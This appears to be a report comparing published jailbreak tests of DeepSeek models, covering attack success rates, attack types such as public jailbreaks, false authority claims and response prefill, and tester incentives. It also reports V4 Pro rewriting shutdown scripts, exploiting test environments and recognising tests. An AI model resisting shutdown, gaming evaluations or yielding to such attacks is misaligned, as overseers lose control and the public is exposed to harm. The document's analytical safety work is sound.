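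In SPLX's tests, V3.1's safety score rose from 12.26 to 90.35 with a basic prompt and to 98.53 with a hardened one. SPLX credits the hardened prompt with the full increase, but hardening added only about 8 of the 86 points. A few ordinary instructions seem to have prevented most of the safety failures, which is good news for companies deploying V3.1. The results support SPLX's hardening tool less strongly than its claim suggests.

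The security scores are harder to compare across configurations because SPLX changed the set of probes. Some attacks make sense only when the model has instructions. A tester can't check whether a model leaks its system prompt if it has none, or whether it recommends a competitor if it hasn't been told which company it represents. SPLX therefore added probes when it introduced the basic prompt, and it attributes the drop in security from 50.42 to 41.07 to this broader set. These scores don't show whether the basic prompt made V3.1 more or less secure against the original probes, or had no effect.

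For the same reason, the rise from 50.42 to 72.60 doesn't measure the effect of hardening. Comparing the basic prompt's 41.07 with the hardened prompt's 72.60 is a better measure, provided that SPLX used the same probes for both. Even with the hardened prompt, V3.1 would have failed more than a quarter of the security probes, and SPLX did not consider it ready for business use.

The hardened scores may also be too high. SPLX's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) explains that the tool rewrites the system prompt after each round of failures and retests the model until it resists the original attacks. If SPLX then calculated the final scores from those same attacks, they partly measure how well the prompt was fitted to a known test. SPLX doesn't report using a new set of attacks, which would show whether the prompt also protects against others.

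SPLX's products include automated red-teaming, prompt hardening and runtime guardrails, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*. The company therefore sells both the tests and the fixes, and a low score without a system prompt followed by a high one with SPLX's prompt is an effective demonstration for customers. In November, six weeks after the V3.1 test, the cloud security company Zscaler (2025) announced that it had bought SPLX.

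### What a test without instructions measures

V3.1 had a low safety score without a system prompt, but the other models that SPLX put through similar tests that summer also had low scores, all below 40.

| Model | Safety, no system prompt | Safety, basic prompt | Safety, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.42 | 98.81 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.47 | 65.08 | 82.70 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.37 | 98.94 | 99.86 |
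| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.26 | 90.35 | 98.53 |
| GPT-5 | 13.57 | 57.15 | 51.57 |
| GPT-4o | 20.06 | 94.54 | 97.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26.63 | 99.30 | 99.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.72 | 99.20 | 98.77 |

The models' ranking without a system prompt poorly predicts their ranking with one. Grok 4 had the lowest score without a prompt but passed nearly every test with basic instructions. V3.1 and GPT-5 scored almost the same without a prompt but were 33 points apart with the basic one. More elaborate instructions don't always help, since GPT-5's score fell slightly with the hardened prompt.

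The tests were not identical, however, and the security scores are especially hard to compare across reports. SPLX used more than 1,000 scenarios in July and early August and more than 3,000 by late August. In July it gave GPT-4o a security score of 33.78 without a system prompt, but SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published less than a month later, gives 81.95 for the same configuration. GPT-4o's safety score rose only from 18.04 to 20.06. SPLX doesn't explain the increase in the security score, which is larger than most of the differences between models.

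The fairest comparison for V3.1 is with Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which SPLX tested four weeks earlier with the same three configurations and the same stated number of scenarios. According to SPLX's *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025), Opus scored 53.27 for security with the basic prompt, 12 points above V3.1, and 87.61 with the hardened prompt, 15 points above V3.1. It also scored higher on safety in all three configurations. This is moderate evidence that V3.1 was easier to attack than a leading closed model, although Anthropic's filters may have contributed to the difference.

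The V3.1 results can't show whether DeepSeek's newer model was safer than R1, because there is no equivalent comparison between the two. SPLX's earlier test of R1 and OpenAI's o1 used fewer scenarios and only a hardened system prompt for a financial chatbot.

Some of SPLX's scores measure very little when the model has no system prompt. Business alignment was near zero for every model, including 1.94 for Opus 4.1 and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4 in SPLX's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), because a model can't follow company rules it hasn't been given. The same applies to some of the safety failures SPLX reports. Its examples from V3.1 include a joke full of swearing, which many users would accept from a general chatbot, but also instructions for an explosive, which a model should refuse without being told.

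A test without a system prompt is still useful for harmful requests of the second kind because it measures the refusals the developer trained into the model. But the result depends heavily on the attacks. SPLX's safety score implies a failure rate of nearly 88% for V3.1 without a system prompt, while Cisco measured 18% in a single-turn test of the same model. Cisco doesn't mention using a system prompt, and SPLX doesn't report how many messages each scenario took, so it is hard to tell how much of the 70-point difference comes from the system prompt, multi-turn attacks or the choice of prompts.

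The relevant configuration depends on who controls the model, as it does with DeepSeek's filters. A bank's customers can't easily remove the system prompt from its chatbot, but someone who runs the weights can leave the prompt blank or use it to tell the model to comply.

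## Tests of V3.2 and the first V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it remained the company's main model until the preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Testers published much less about V3.2 than about R1, including very few jailbreak rates. V4 Pro has received more attention. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that the model refused every harmful request made directly but complied almost every time under three kinds of attack. Other testers, using different attacks, measured success rates as low as 2%.

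### The thin record on V3.2

According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's documentation for the new models did not mention any safety testing before release, though the company may have run such tests and kept the results private.

The closest thing to a published rate is for V3.2-Exp, the experimental version released on 29 September 2025. Promptfoo (2025) tested it with more than 1,600 probes in 39 categories, the same number of categories as in its tests of R1 and R1-0528. The overall figure was 50.5%, which appears to be the pass rate. The failure rate would then be 49.5%, compared with 46.5% for R1 and 59.6% for R1-0528.

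The category rates suggest that Promptfoo again used 45 probes per category. If so, chance can't explain V3.2-Exp's ten-point improvement over R1-0528, but it might explain the three-point difference from R1. V3.2-Exp therefore seems to have reversed most of the decline in safety from R1 to R1-0528. This evidence is weak, however, because the probes may have changed between runs, and because Promptfoo describes V3.2-Exp as answering without a chain of thought, whereas R1 always reasons first.

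Like Promptfoo's earlier averages, the 49.5% is not purely a jailbreak rate. V3.2-Exp did best on intellectual property theft, passing 91% of the probes, and worst on malicious code, passing 24%.

One paper does attack the final V3.2 with jailbreaks, but it measures harm in a simulated home. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used V3.2 and GPT-4o to plan a household robot's actions. It gave the robot 300 unsafe instructions, applied five jailbreaks and compared six guardrails. An attack succeeded if the home ended up in the harmful state, for example with a fire. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases on average, and the trends for V3.2 were largely similar.

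These rates depend on the robot's competence as well as on how often the planner refuses. If V3.2 agreed to start a fire but planned the steps badly, the attack would count as a failure, though a test of text answers would probably count it as a success.

Two public trackers might have filled the gap. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025, before V3.2 came out. The platform covers 15 developers, including DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, so at least one DeepSeek score from that period must have been 80 or below. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a second version of the platform in July 2026, which could include a V3.2 score measured in the same way as other models' scores.

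FAR.AI launched the other tracker, also in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four American companies but no DeepSeek models.

Too little has been published to say with confidence whether V3.2 was easier or harder to jailbreak than V3.1. The best remaining evidence is indirect and comes from FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro.

### FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro

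FAR.AI published its test on 11 May 2026, so it used the April preview. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports these results for the three attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for V3.2 | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
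| False claim of authority | The user's message and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill, which supplies the start of the model's answer | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The success rate was at least 98% in every domain. The times measure how long it took to prepare the attack text, which an attacker can then reuse on many requests without changing it.

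FAR.AI describes the attackers as low-skill. That is fair for the public jailbreak, which anyone could copy. It is less certain for the other two attacks, because FAR.AI's researchers are experienced at this work and a beginner might need far more than 45 or 150 minutes. But a beginner would have no reason to develop a new attack when the public one worked every time.

FAR.AI doesn't state how many requests it used. If the 99.6% is the share of all requests in the test, there must have been at least 223, because with fewer requests a single failure would have produced a lower rate. A test of 250 requests, with 50 in each of five domains, would fit all the published rates. One failed request would then give 98% in its domain and 99.6% overall. With 250 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the public jailbreak would run from 98.5% to 100%, and the true rate for direct requests could be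 at most about 1.5%. The size of the test is therefore probably not a serious weakness.

FAR.AI doesn't identify the judge either, which matters more because a lenient judge could have inflated the rates. It reports that the jailbroken model gave detailed answers and kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which makes it less likely that the answers counted as successes were mostly vague. But it gives no scores, and good results on ordinary tasks wouldn't prove that the harmful answers were correct.

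FAR.AI ran the three attacks through DeepSeek's official API, so any filters active there failed to stop them. The results may not apply to the DeepSeek app, since FAR.AI did not test whether a risk control system like R1's would have caught the attacks.

### What the reused jailbreak shows

Someone had shared the public jailbreak on social media as an attack on V3.2, and FAR.AI used it unchanged on V4 Pro. FAR.AI doesn't report how often the jailbreak worked on V3.2, and the post shows only that it worked at least sometimes.

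Even so, V4 Pro was not noticeably more resistant to this attack than V3.2, because the attack succeeded on every request to V4 Pro. The attack's success rate on the same requests to V3.2 could only have been equal or lower.

V4 Pro may still have been better than V3.2 against other attacks, since DeepSeek could have trained it to resist other jailbreaks and missed this one. The result also doesn't show how often V3.2 answered direct requests, so V4 Pro's perfect refusal rate on them might be an improvement or might match V3.2's.

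It is still surprising that DeepSeek had not blocked this jailbreak, because a fixed public text is one of the easiest attacks to train against. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated texts.

FAR.AI concludes that the known vulnerability "remains completely unpatched". DeepSeek may have neglected it, but less than five months passed between the two releases, so the company may also have finished V4 Pro's safety training before the jailbreak became well known. DeepSeek had another chance to fix it in the August version of V4 Pro. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found that version safer than its predecessor but still fragile.

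FAR.AI also points out that a developer can't patch open weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek could block the jailbreak in its own service or train a new version to refuse it, but the April weights will remain vulnerable.

The weights of both models are public, so FAR.AI or anyone else who has its requests could easily obtain the missing V3.2 rate by running all three attacks on that model. But if V3.2 also failed nearly every time, the comparison would have the same ceiling problem as CAISI's 2025 test.

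### Other tests of V4 Pro

Superagent.sh ran and wrote *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026) for Ubicloud, a cloud company. The study compared V4 Pro with two other open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Like FAR.AI, Superagent.sh accessed V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API.

The study has a standard part, based on public benchmarks, and an adaptive part, in which an AI agent invented attacks for each model. It scores five areas, but only refusals and jailbreaks concern harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer behavior. The brackets show how many of the agent's attack ideas succeeded.

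| Model | Refusals, standard | Jailbreaks, standard | Refusals, adaptive | Jailbreaks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100 | 91.7 (1 of 12) | 91.7 (1 of 12) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100 | 50.0 (6 of 12) | 58.3 (5 of 12) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 33.3 (8 of 12) | 83.3 (2 of 12) |
| V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 25.0 (9 of 12) | 25.0 (9 of 12) |

V4 Pro scored lowest in all four columns. Its overall scores were 78.9 on the standard tests and 35.3 on the adaptive ones. These are averages that also cover prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy, so they are less useful as measures of jailbreak resistance.

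Ubicloud's standard jailbreak score of 93.5 for V4 Pro comes from a static test, which may explain why it looks hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's results. The score combines jailbreak texts produced by two methods, PAIR and GCG. PAIR texts succeeded on 11% of requests, which implies about 2% for GCG texts. Both methods normally search for a wording that works on a particular target, but Ubicloud used ready-made texts from a public collection, JailbreakBench, that had probably been written to break older models.

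FAR.AI's attacks were also static, but one had been made for V4 Pro's immediate predecessor, and FAR.AI's researchers apparently developed the other two themselves. Static jailbreaks thus succeeded on between about 2% and 100% of requests to the same model. A low success rate for one collection of old jailbreaks is poor evidence that a model is safe, even though the test is easy to repeat.

Ubicloud's adaptive jailbreak score of 25 is closer to FAR.AI's findings, but the drop from 93.5 reflects a different scoring rule as well as better attacks. In the standard part, a judge read only the final answer. In the adaptive part, an attack also succeeded if the model refused in its answer but produced the harmful material in its chain of thought. Ubicloud reports that this pattern drove V4 Pro's low score.

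The adaptive scores are also rough, as Ubicloud acknowledges. The agent chose about 12 ideas for each model and area, so one success changes a score by about eight points. If the ideas were a random sample, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between nine successes against V4 Pro and two against Nemotron, but it could easily explain the gap between nine against V4 Pro and five against Kimi. The ideas weren't a random sample, because the agent tried different ones on each model and started from the weaknesses that the standard tests had found. This may have made the weakest model look even weaker.

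Ubicloud's comparison with Claude needs more caution than its comparison of the open models. Anthropic's service includes safeguards around the model, and Ubicloud suggests that these explain most of Claude's advantage. Opus 4.8 also helped run and write the study in which it came first, although GLM-5.2 carried out the attacks.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), by contrast, ranks V4 Pro best of the four models it tested. This audit for Anzen Research, published on 10 August, is mainly about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and includes V4 Pro for comparison. It uses StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores harmful answers from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. V4 Pro scored 0.032, compared with 0.048 for Kimi K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

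This was probably closer to a test of direct requests, although Agarwal presents it as a test of jailbreak resistance. The Kimi K3 run used 313 prompts, the number of plain harmful questions in StrongREJECT, and Agarwal doesn't mention adding a jailbreak to them. Ubicloud's refusal score for V4 Pro averages StrongREJECT and HarmBench. The model scored 70.5 on HarmBench, so its StrongREJECT score must have been about 98.3 out of 100. On Agarwal's scale that is 0.017, close to the 0.032 in the audit.

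If so, Agarwal's result doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's. Both found that V4 Pro rarely helps when someone asks for something harmful in a single plain message. But the audit's ranking is then weak evidence of which of the four models is hardest to jailbreak. The models also ran through different services, and Agarwal warns that a provider's filters can change the results. V4 Pro ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts.

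Ubicloud's HarmBench test is the exception to these reliable refusals, as V4 Pro refused only 70.5% of the requests while the other three models refused 96% to 99%. V4 Pro's result is close to R1's in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, though the two tests used different selections of requests and possibly different judges. V4 Pro's result is also a reason not to treat FAR.AI's 0% as proof that DeepSeek has solved the problem of direct requests. FAR.AI asked only about very serious harms, which a developer would probably address first when training a model to refuse. HarmBench also covers less serious harms, such as copyright violations.

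V4 Pro is near the bottom of the 2026 rankings for resistance to attack. Ubicloud found it the weakest of three open-weight models, and CAISI thought it might be weaker than GLM-5.2. FAR.AI tested no other model alongside it in May, so those results can't be used to rank it.

### Whether the gap is peculiar to DeepSeek

FAR.AI found almost the same gap six months later in a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests but with up to 99.4% under a response-prefill attack that used one short, fixed text for every request. The same general type of attack had succeeded on 99.6% of requests to V4 Pro.

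Response prefill is a particular problem for open-weight models because anyone who runs the weights controls all the text that the model continues, including the beginning of its answer. The developer of a closed model can decline to offer prefill. The Kimi result therefore suggests that V4 Pro's weakness to prefill is common among open-weight models and not a sign of unusual carelessness at DeepSeek.

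Unlike prefill, the public jailbreak needs only an ordinary user's message. Developers can train open-weight models to resist such attacks fairly well, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did in CAISI's 2025 test. V4 Pro's 100% failure rate under an old public jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence of a problem specific to DeepSeek than its failure under prefill.

A wide gap between direct requests and attacks is not new, however, or limited to Chinese models. Google's small Gemma 2 had one in the Thoughtology test, and FAR.AI's leaderboard found serious weaknesses in two closed American models. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had put together:

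| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If FAR.AI graded both tests similarly, all three of its attacks on V4 Pro would count as universal in every domain it tested. That would group V4 Pro with Grok and Gemini, but FAR.AI would need to run the leaderboard's attacks on V4 Pro to show whether it is better or worse than those models.

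*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. It attributes the two strongest models' results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. DeepSeek could add these defences to its own service, but they would not protect downloaded copies of the model.

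Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, also reports low attack success rates for a recent closed model. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. These rates are averages over many attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's rates for three attacks that worked especially well.

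A near-perfect refusal rate on direct requests can also depend on how openly the requests state their purpose. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. CAISI had earlier found the same with GLM-5.2. FAR.AI describes its direct requests to V4 Pro as harmful and high-risk, and the model might have refused fewer of them if they had looked like ordinary security work.

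## Concordia AI's November 2026 test of two V4 Pro versions

On 25 November 2026, Concordia AI published a test of V4 Pro's August version and April preview. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the test. Concordia AI reported in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that safety had "improved substantially", but that adaptive jailbreaks cut the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. These findings are compatible, but they don't establish whether the August version is harder to jailbreak than the April one.

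### How Concordia tested the model

The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the people meant to oversee it. Le Monde Informatique describes an 84-page report with 36 tests. Sixteen measure what the model can do, 13 measure how it behaves and whether it is inclined towards dangerous uses, and seven measure its resistance to attack. Only those seven are clearly jailbreak tests. If they are spread evenly over the five areas, each area has only one or two.

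Concordia tested V4 Pro with and without added guardrails, and ran the same assessment on Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. All testing was black-box, meaning the testers only sent messages through an API and read the answers. An attacker could also alter V4 Pro's weights, so the results under attack are a lower limit on V4 Pro's vulnerability, as in CAISI's tests.

Concordia also checked whether the benchmark questions might have been in a model's training data, and read the logs for refusals in the capability tests. A model that refuses a chemistry question gets no marks for it, so it looks less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Concordia also found some tendency for the models to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though few exact shortcuts existed.

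The capability results give some idea of how much a successful jailbreak could help an attacker. V4 Pro was behind the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thinks it could make some laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without the relevant knowledge. Le Monde Informatique adds that these results don't establish that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

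### What "improved substantially" refers to

The public summary of the assessment omits both versions' safety scores and doesn't specify whether Concordia also ran the jailbreak attacks on the April version. "Improved substantially" could therefore mean that the August version behaves better when it isn't under attack, or that it also resists attacks better.

The summary's wording suggests the first meaning, because Concordia contrasts the improvement with "weaker protection against deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards". Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, relays a similar account from the South China Morning Post that the August version is much safer than April's, but the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around. Neither account mentions a smaller loss under attack than in April.

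The only improvement Concordia describes in any detail concerns manipulation rather than jailbreaking. The August version was much more inclined than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less so than the other models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were also easier to spot, which Concordia counts as lower capability.

The two meanings differ greatly. In a hypothetical example, the April version scores 65 without an attack and the August version scores 90. An attack cuts the August version's score by 50 points, to 40. The table shows three possible results for the April version under the same attack.

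| April score under attack | April version's fall | August score under attack | Change for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 points | 40 | August version is harder to jailbreak |
| 40 | 25 points | 40 | None |
| 50 | 15 points | 40 | August version is easier to jailbreak |

In all three rows, the August version's safety score without an attack is 25 points higher than the April version's. In the second row, the August version's score drops twice as much under attack, although both versions end up with the same score. A model that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how vulnerable the model is.

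In earlier tests, the April version refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests about very serious harms but far fewer of the broader HarmBench requests. A substantial gain without attacks could therefore come from less serious harms, requests whose harmful purpose is less obvious, or the tests of manipulation and loss of control. The April version had far more room to improve under attack, since FAR.AI's jailbreaks had succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

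### Turning a fall in score into an attack success rate

A fall of 40 to 65 points is the difference between the scores without and with an attack. An ASR describes only the result with the attack, so the fall does not mean that 40% to 65% of the attacks succeeded.

The conversion is simple if the safety score is the percentage of requests that get a safe answer. With S for the score without an attack and d for the fall,

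ASR under attack = 100 − (S − d) = (100 − S) + d

The term in brackets is the direct-request rate. The table applies the formula to some hypothetical starting scores.

| Score without an attack | ASR after a 40-point fall | ASR after a 65-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 65% |
| 90 | 50% | 75% |
| 80 | 60% | 85% |
| 70 | 70% | 95% |

A fall of 40 points therefore implies an ASR of at least 40%. Under this assumption, attacks on the August version succeeded at least about 40% of the time in the domain where it did best, and at least about 65% of the time where its score fell furthest. Both rates could be as high as 100%. FAR.AI's rates for the April version lie within that range, so Concordia's figures are consistent with either a large improvement since April or none.

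The formula fails if the score has a different meaning. Some benchmarks grade how harmful each answer is and then average the grades. Five fully harmful answers and five refusals would give a score of 50 and an ASR of 50%. Ten half-harmful answers would also give a score of 50, but the ASR would be 100% if a half-harmful answer counts as a success for the attacker, and 0% if only a fully harmful answer does. A reader would need the grade for each answer and the threshold for success to calculate the ASR.

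The number of tries also matters because Concordia's attacks were adaptive. The score could be based on the last answer in each attack, the worst answer, or the average of all answers. Using the worst answer gives something like an ASR per request, while averaging gives something like an ASR per attempt. Without knowing the number of tries and the scoring method, readers could not compare even exact scores for each domain with Cisco's or FAR.AI's rates.

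### How much the guardrails helped

Guardrails raised the August version's scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia doesn't match these gains to the falls, so subtracting one range from the other doesn't give the remaining loss. A domain that lost 65 points and regained 18.2 would still be about 47 points below its normal score, while one that lost 40 and regained 47.3 would end up above it, which is possible if the guardrails also stop some harmful answers to plain requests.

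If the score fell by at least 40 points in every domain, it was at most 60 under attack. Guardrails added only 18.2 points in one domain, so the score there would have reached at most about 78. If the scores are percentages of safe answers, attackers still succeeded at least about 22% of the time in that domain with the guardrails on. DeepSeek's own test of R1 with risk control found a rate of only 4.3%, but it used a different model, probably different guardrails, and attacks that did not adapt.

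A gain in points also depends on how many failures there were to prevent. In *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks of agents that work in real operating systems, a simple guardrail cut the ASR from 71.51% to 18.23% for agents based on DeepSeek's V3.2, and from 40.64% to 9.97% for those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drops were 53 and 31 points, but the guardrail stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks in both cases. Readers can make this comparison only if the rates before and after are published. The large gain in biology may likewise be due to V4 Pro having failed more often there, rather than to the guardrails working particularly well on biology.

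It isn't fully clear what the guardrails were. Concordia contrasts unguarded use with access through "a guarded API", which suggests filters on the service. But the guardrails also made V4 Pro less likely to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. There is no obvious reason a filter for dangerous text would catch that, so the guardrails may have included safety instructions to the model. The guardrail in *LITMUS* was of this kind, and required the agent to consider the risks before it acted. The distinction matters for a company that runs V4 Pro on its own servers, because it could copy instructions in minutes, while a filter like the one DeepSeek built for R1 would take more work.

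Concordia reported that, with guardrails on, V4 Pro was as safe as or safer than the comparable open-weight models. A fair ranking would require testing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 with guardrails too, but the summary doesn't specify whether Concordia did so. It also gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score.

### Evaluation awareness

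A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in normal use. Signs of this evaluation awareness include remarks in the model's chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial. Concordia often found such signs on some well-known benchmarks, including Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and advises care in interpreting the results of those two.

The assessment's most widely reported figure came from the shutdown test, in which V4 Pro without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 80% of the unguarded runs showed signs of evaluation awareness. If both percentages refer to the same runs, at least 20% of runs showed both awareness and resistance (40 + 80 − 100), which is at least half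 of the cases of resistance, so V4 Pro did not always comply when it noticed a test. It may have treated the scenario as a game, in which case the 40% figure overstates how often it would resist shutdown in real use, or it may have held back in some runs, in which case the figure understates it. Separate rates for runs with and without signs of awareness would help to show which explanation is right.

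Concordia doesn't name the jailbreak tests among the affected benchmarks, and test awareness is less of a problem for them. If a jailbreak produces working instructions for something dangerous, the attacker has them whether or not the model suspected a test. Refusals are less certain evidence, because a model might refuse a request it recognises from a benchmark but answer a similar one from a real user. That would overstate both the score without an attack and the drop under attack.

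If the August version is better than the April version at recognising tests, some of its improvement on the behavior tests may not carry over to normal use. The summary does not give figures for how often either version recognised tests.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, similarly found that a smaller DeepSeek model had improved but often seemed to recognise the tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of agents based on V4.1 Flash-1017. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when only warned of an imminent shutdown, but in 2% when explicitly told to allow it. Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October. The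 1017 version came out on 17 October, so the earlier runs presumably used other versions. Most of these evaluations are weak evidence about jailbreaks because they measure what an agent does while pursuing an ordinary task, not whether a user can make it answer a harmful request. However, Fangcun did find that the model could follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

### Who paid for the test

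Concordia states that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. According to Stan, Concordia told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed to these limits, and DeepSeek didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Concordia is therefore the only source for these terms, but they are good terms and make this test much more independent than DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1.

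Even with a fixed fee, Concordia has some reason not to embarrass Chinese developers, because it offers consulting on AI safety and may hope for more work from them. It also has ties to Z.ai, the DeepSeek rival that develops GLM 5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from both organizations, including three of the five people who wrote the V4 Pro assessment (Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng). Concordia might therefore favor GLM over V4 Pro in a close comparison, or be more sympathetic to open-weight developers in general, though there is no sign that either happened.

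These incentives affect some findings more than others. The large improvement over April and the good ranking with guardrails on were welcome results for DeepSeek, and the summary gives the fewest numbers for those claims. The heavy losses under attack and the 40% shutdown result were bad publicity for DeepSeek, Concordia's customer, so there is less reason to suspect that Concordia exaggerated them. Fangcun, which took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, also found that the newer model it tested behaved better than its predecessors. This gives the claim of improvement a little independent support, but Fangcun tested a different model and mostly different behavior.

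The assessment came out more than three months after the August weights, too late to influence their release. Tencent had Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan. DeepSeek may now be moving in that direction. On 3 December it published a summary of its risk policy. *DeepSeek划AI安全红线，买它家的模型会不会更靠谱了？* (前沿装备志, 2026) describes the policy, but the article is labeled as AI-generated, so the details need checking against the policy itself. By this account, DeepSeek must test every model with its service's filters switched off before releasing the weights, and the strictness of the review depends on how the model's dangerous capabilities compare with those of the best open-weight and closed models. Concordia placed V4 Pro below the best open-weight models in all five areas, so it would probably fall into the lowest of three tiers, which requires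 a model to pass a safety evaluation but does not require approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee.

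## How far results from different testers can be compared

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for DeepSeek's models range from about 2% to 100%, and the rates for V4 Pro alone span that range. The table shows how the main testers got their figures. "Not given" means the source omits the detail. The source is a press release for the US government's 2025 test and a public summary for Concordia AI's test, so the full reports may contain more.

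| Test | Model and access | Requests | Attack and attempts | Judge | What counts as success | Tester's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1; access not given | 50 from HarmBench | Automated search; limit on tries not given | Refusal-detection software, with people checking | The search found an affirmative answer | Sells AI security |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1 and V3, with and without its filters | 1,120 of its own questions | 2,232 fixed templates, paired with questions at random | GPT-4o | Answer falls short of the company's safety standards | Developed the models |
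| NIST, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1; downloaded weights, according to Ticong | Overtly malicious; number not given | One public jailbreak; tries not given | Not given | The model "responded to" the request | US government, which presented the result as an American win |
| Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | V3.1; black-box access, thinking mode not given | 1,024 private prompts; 96 aims for conversations | One try per prompt; adaptive conversations of five to ten turns on average | Language model | Harmful content, leaked private information or a bypassed restriction | Cisco sells AI security |
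| *Security Stress Test*, May 2026 | V4 Pro (April); DeepSeek's API | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism; number not given | Three fixed attacks; tries not given | Not given | Not given | FAR.AI is a safety research group, and alarming results support its work |
| CAISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro (April); downloaded weights | 30 on cyberattacks; size of biology set not given | Best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | Language models and keyword lists | Full compliance; relevant detail scored separately | US government |
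| Ubicloud, July 2026 | V4 Pro (April); DeepSeek's API | Public benchmarks; about 12 attack ideas per area | Ready-made texts; an adaptive agent | Language model | Harmful final answer, or in the adaptive part a harmful chain of thought | Cloud company |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro (August); API, with and without guardrails | Five risk areas; requests not given | Adaptive; tries not given | Not given | Not given | DeepSeek paid for the test |

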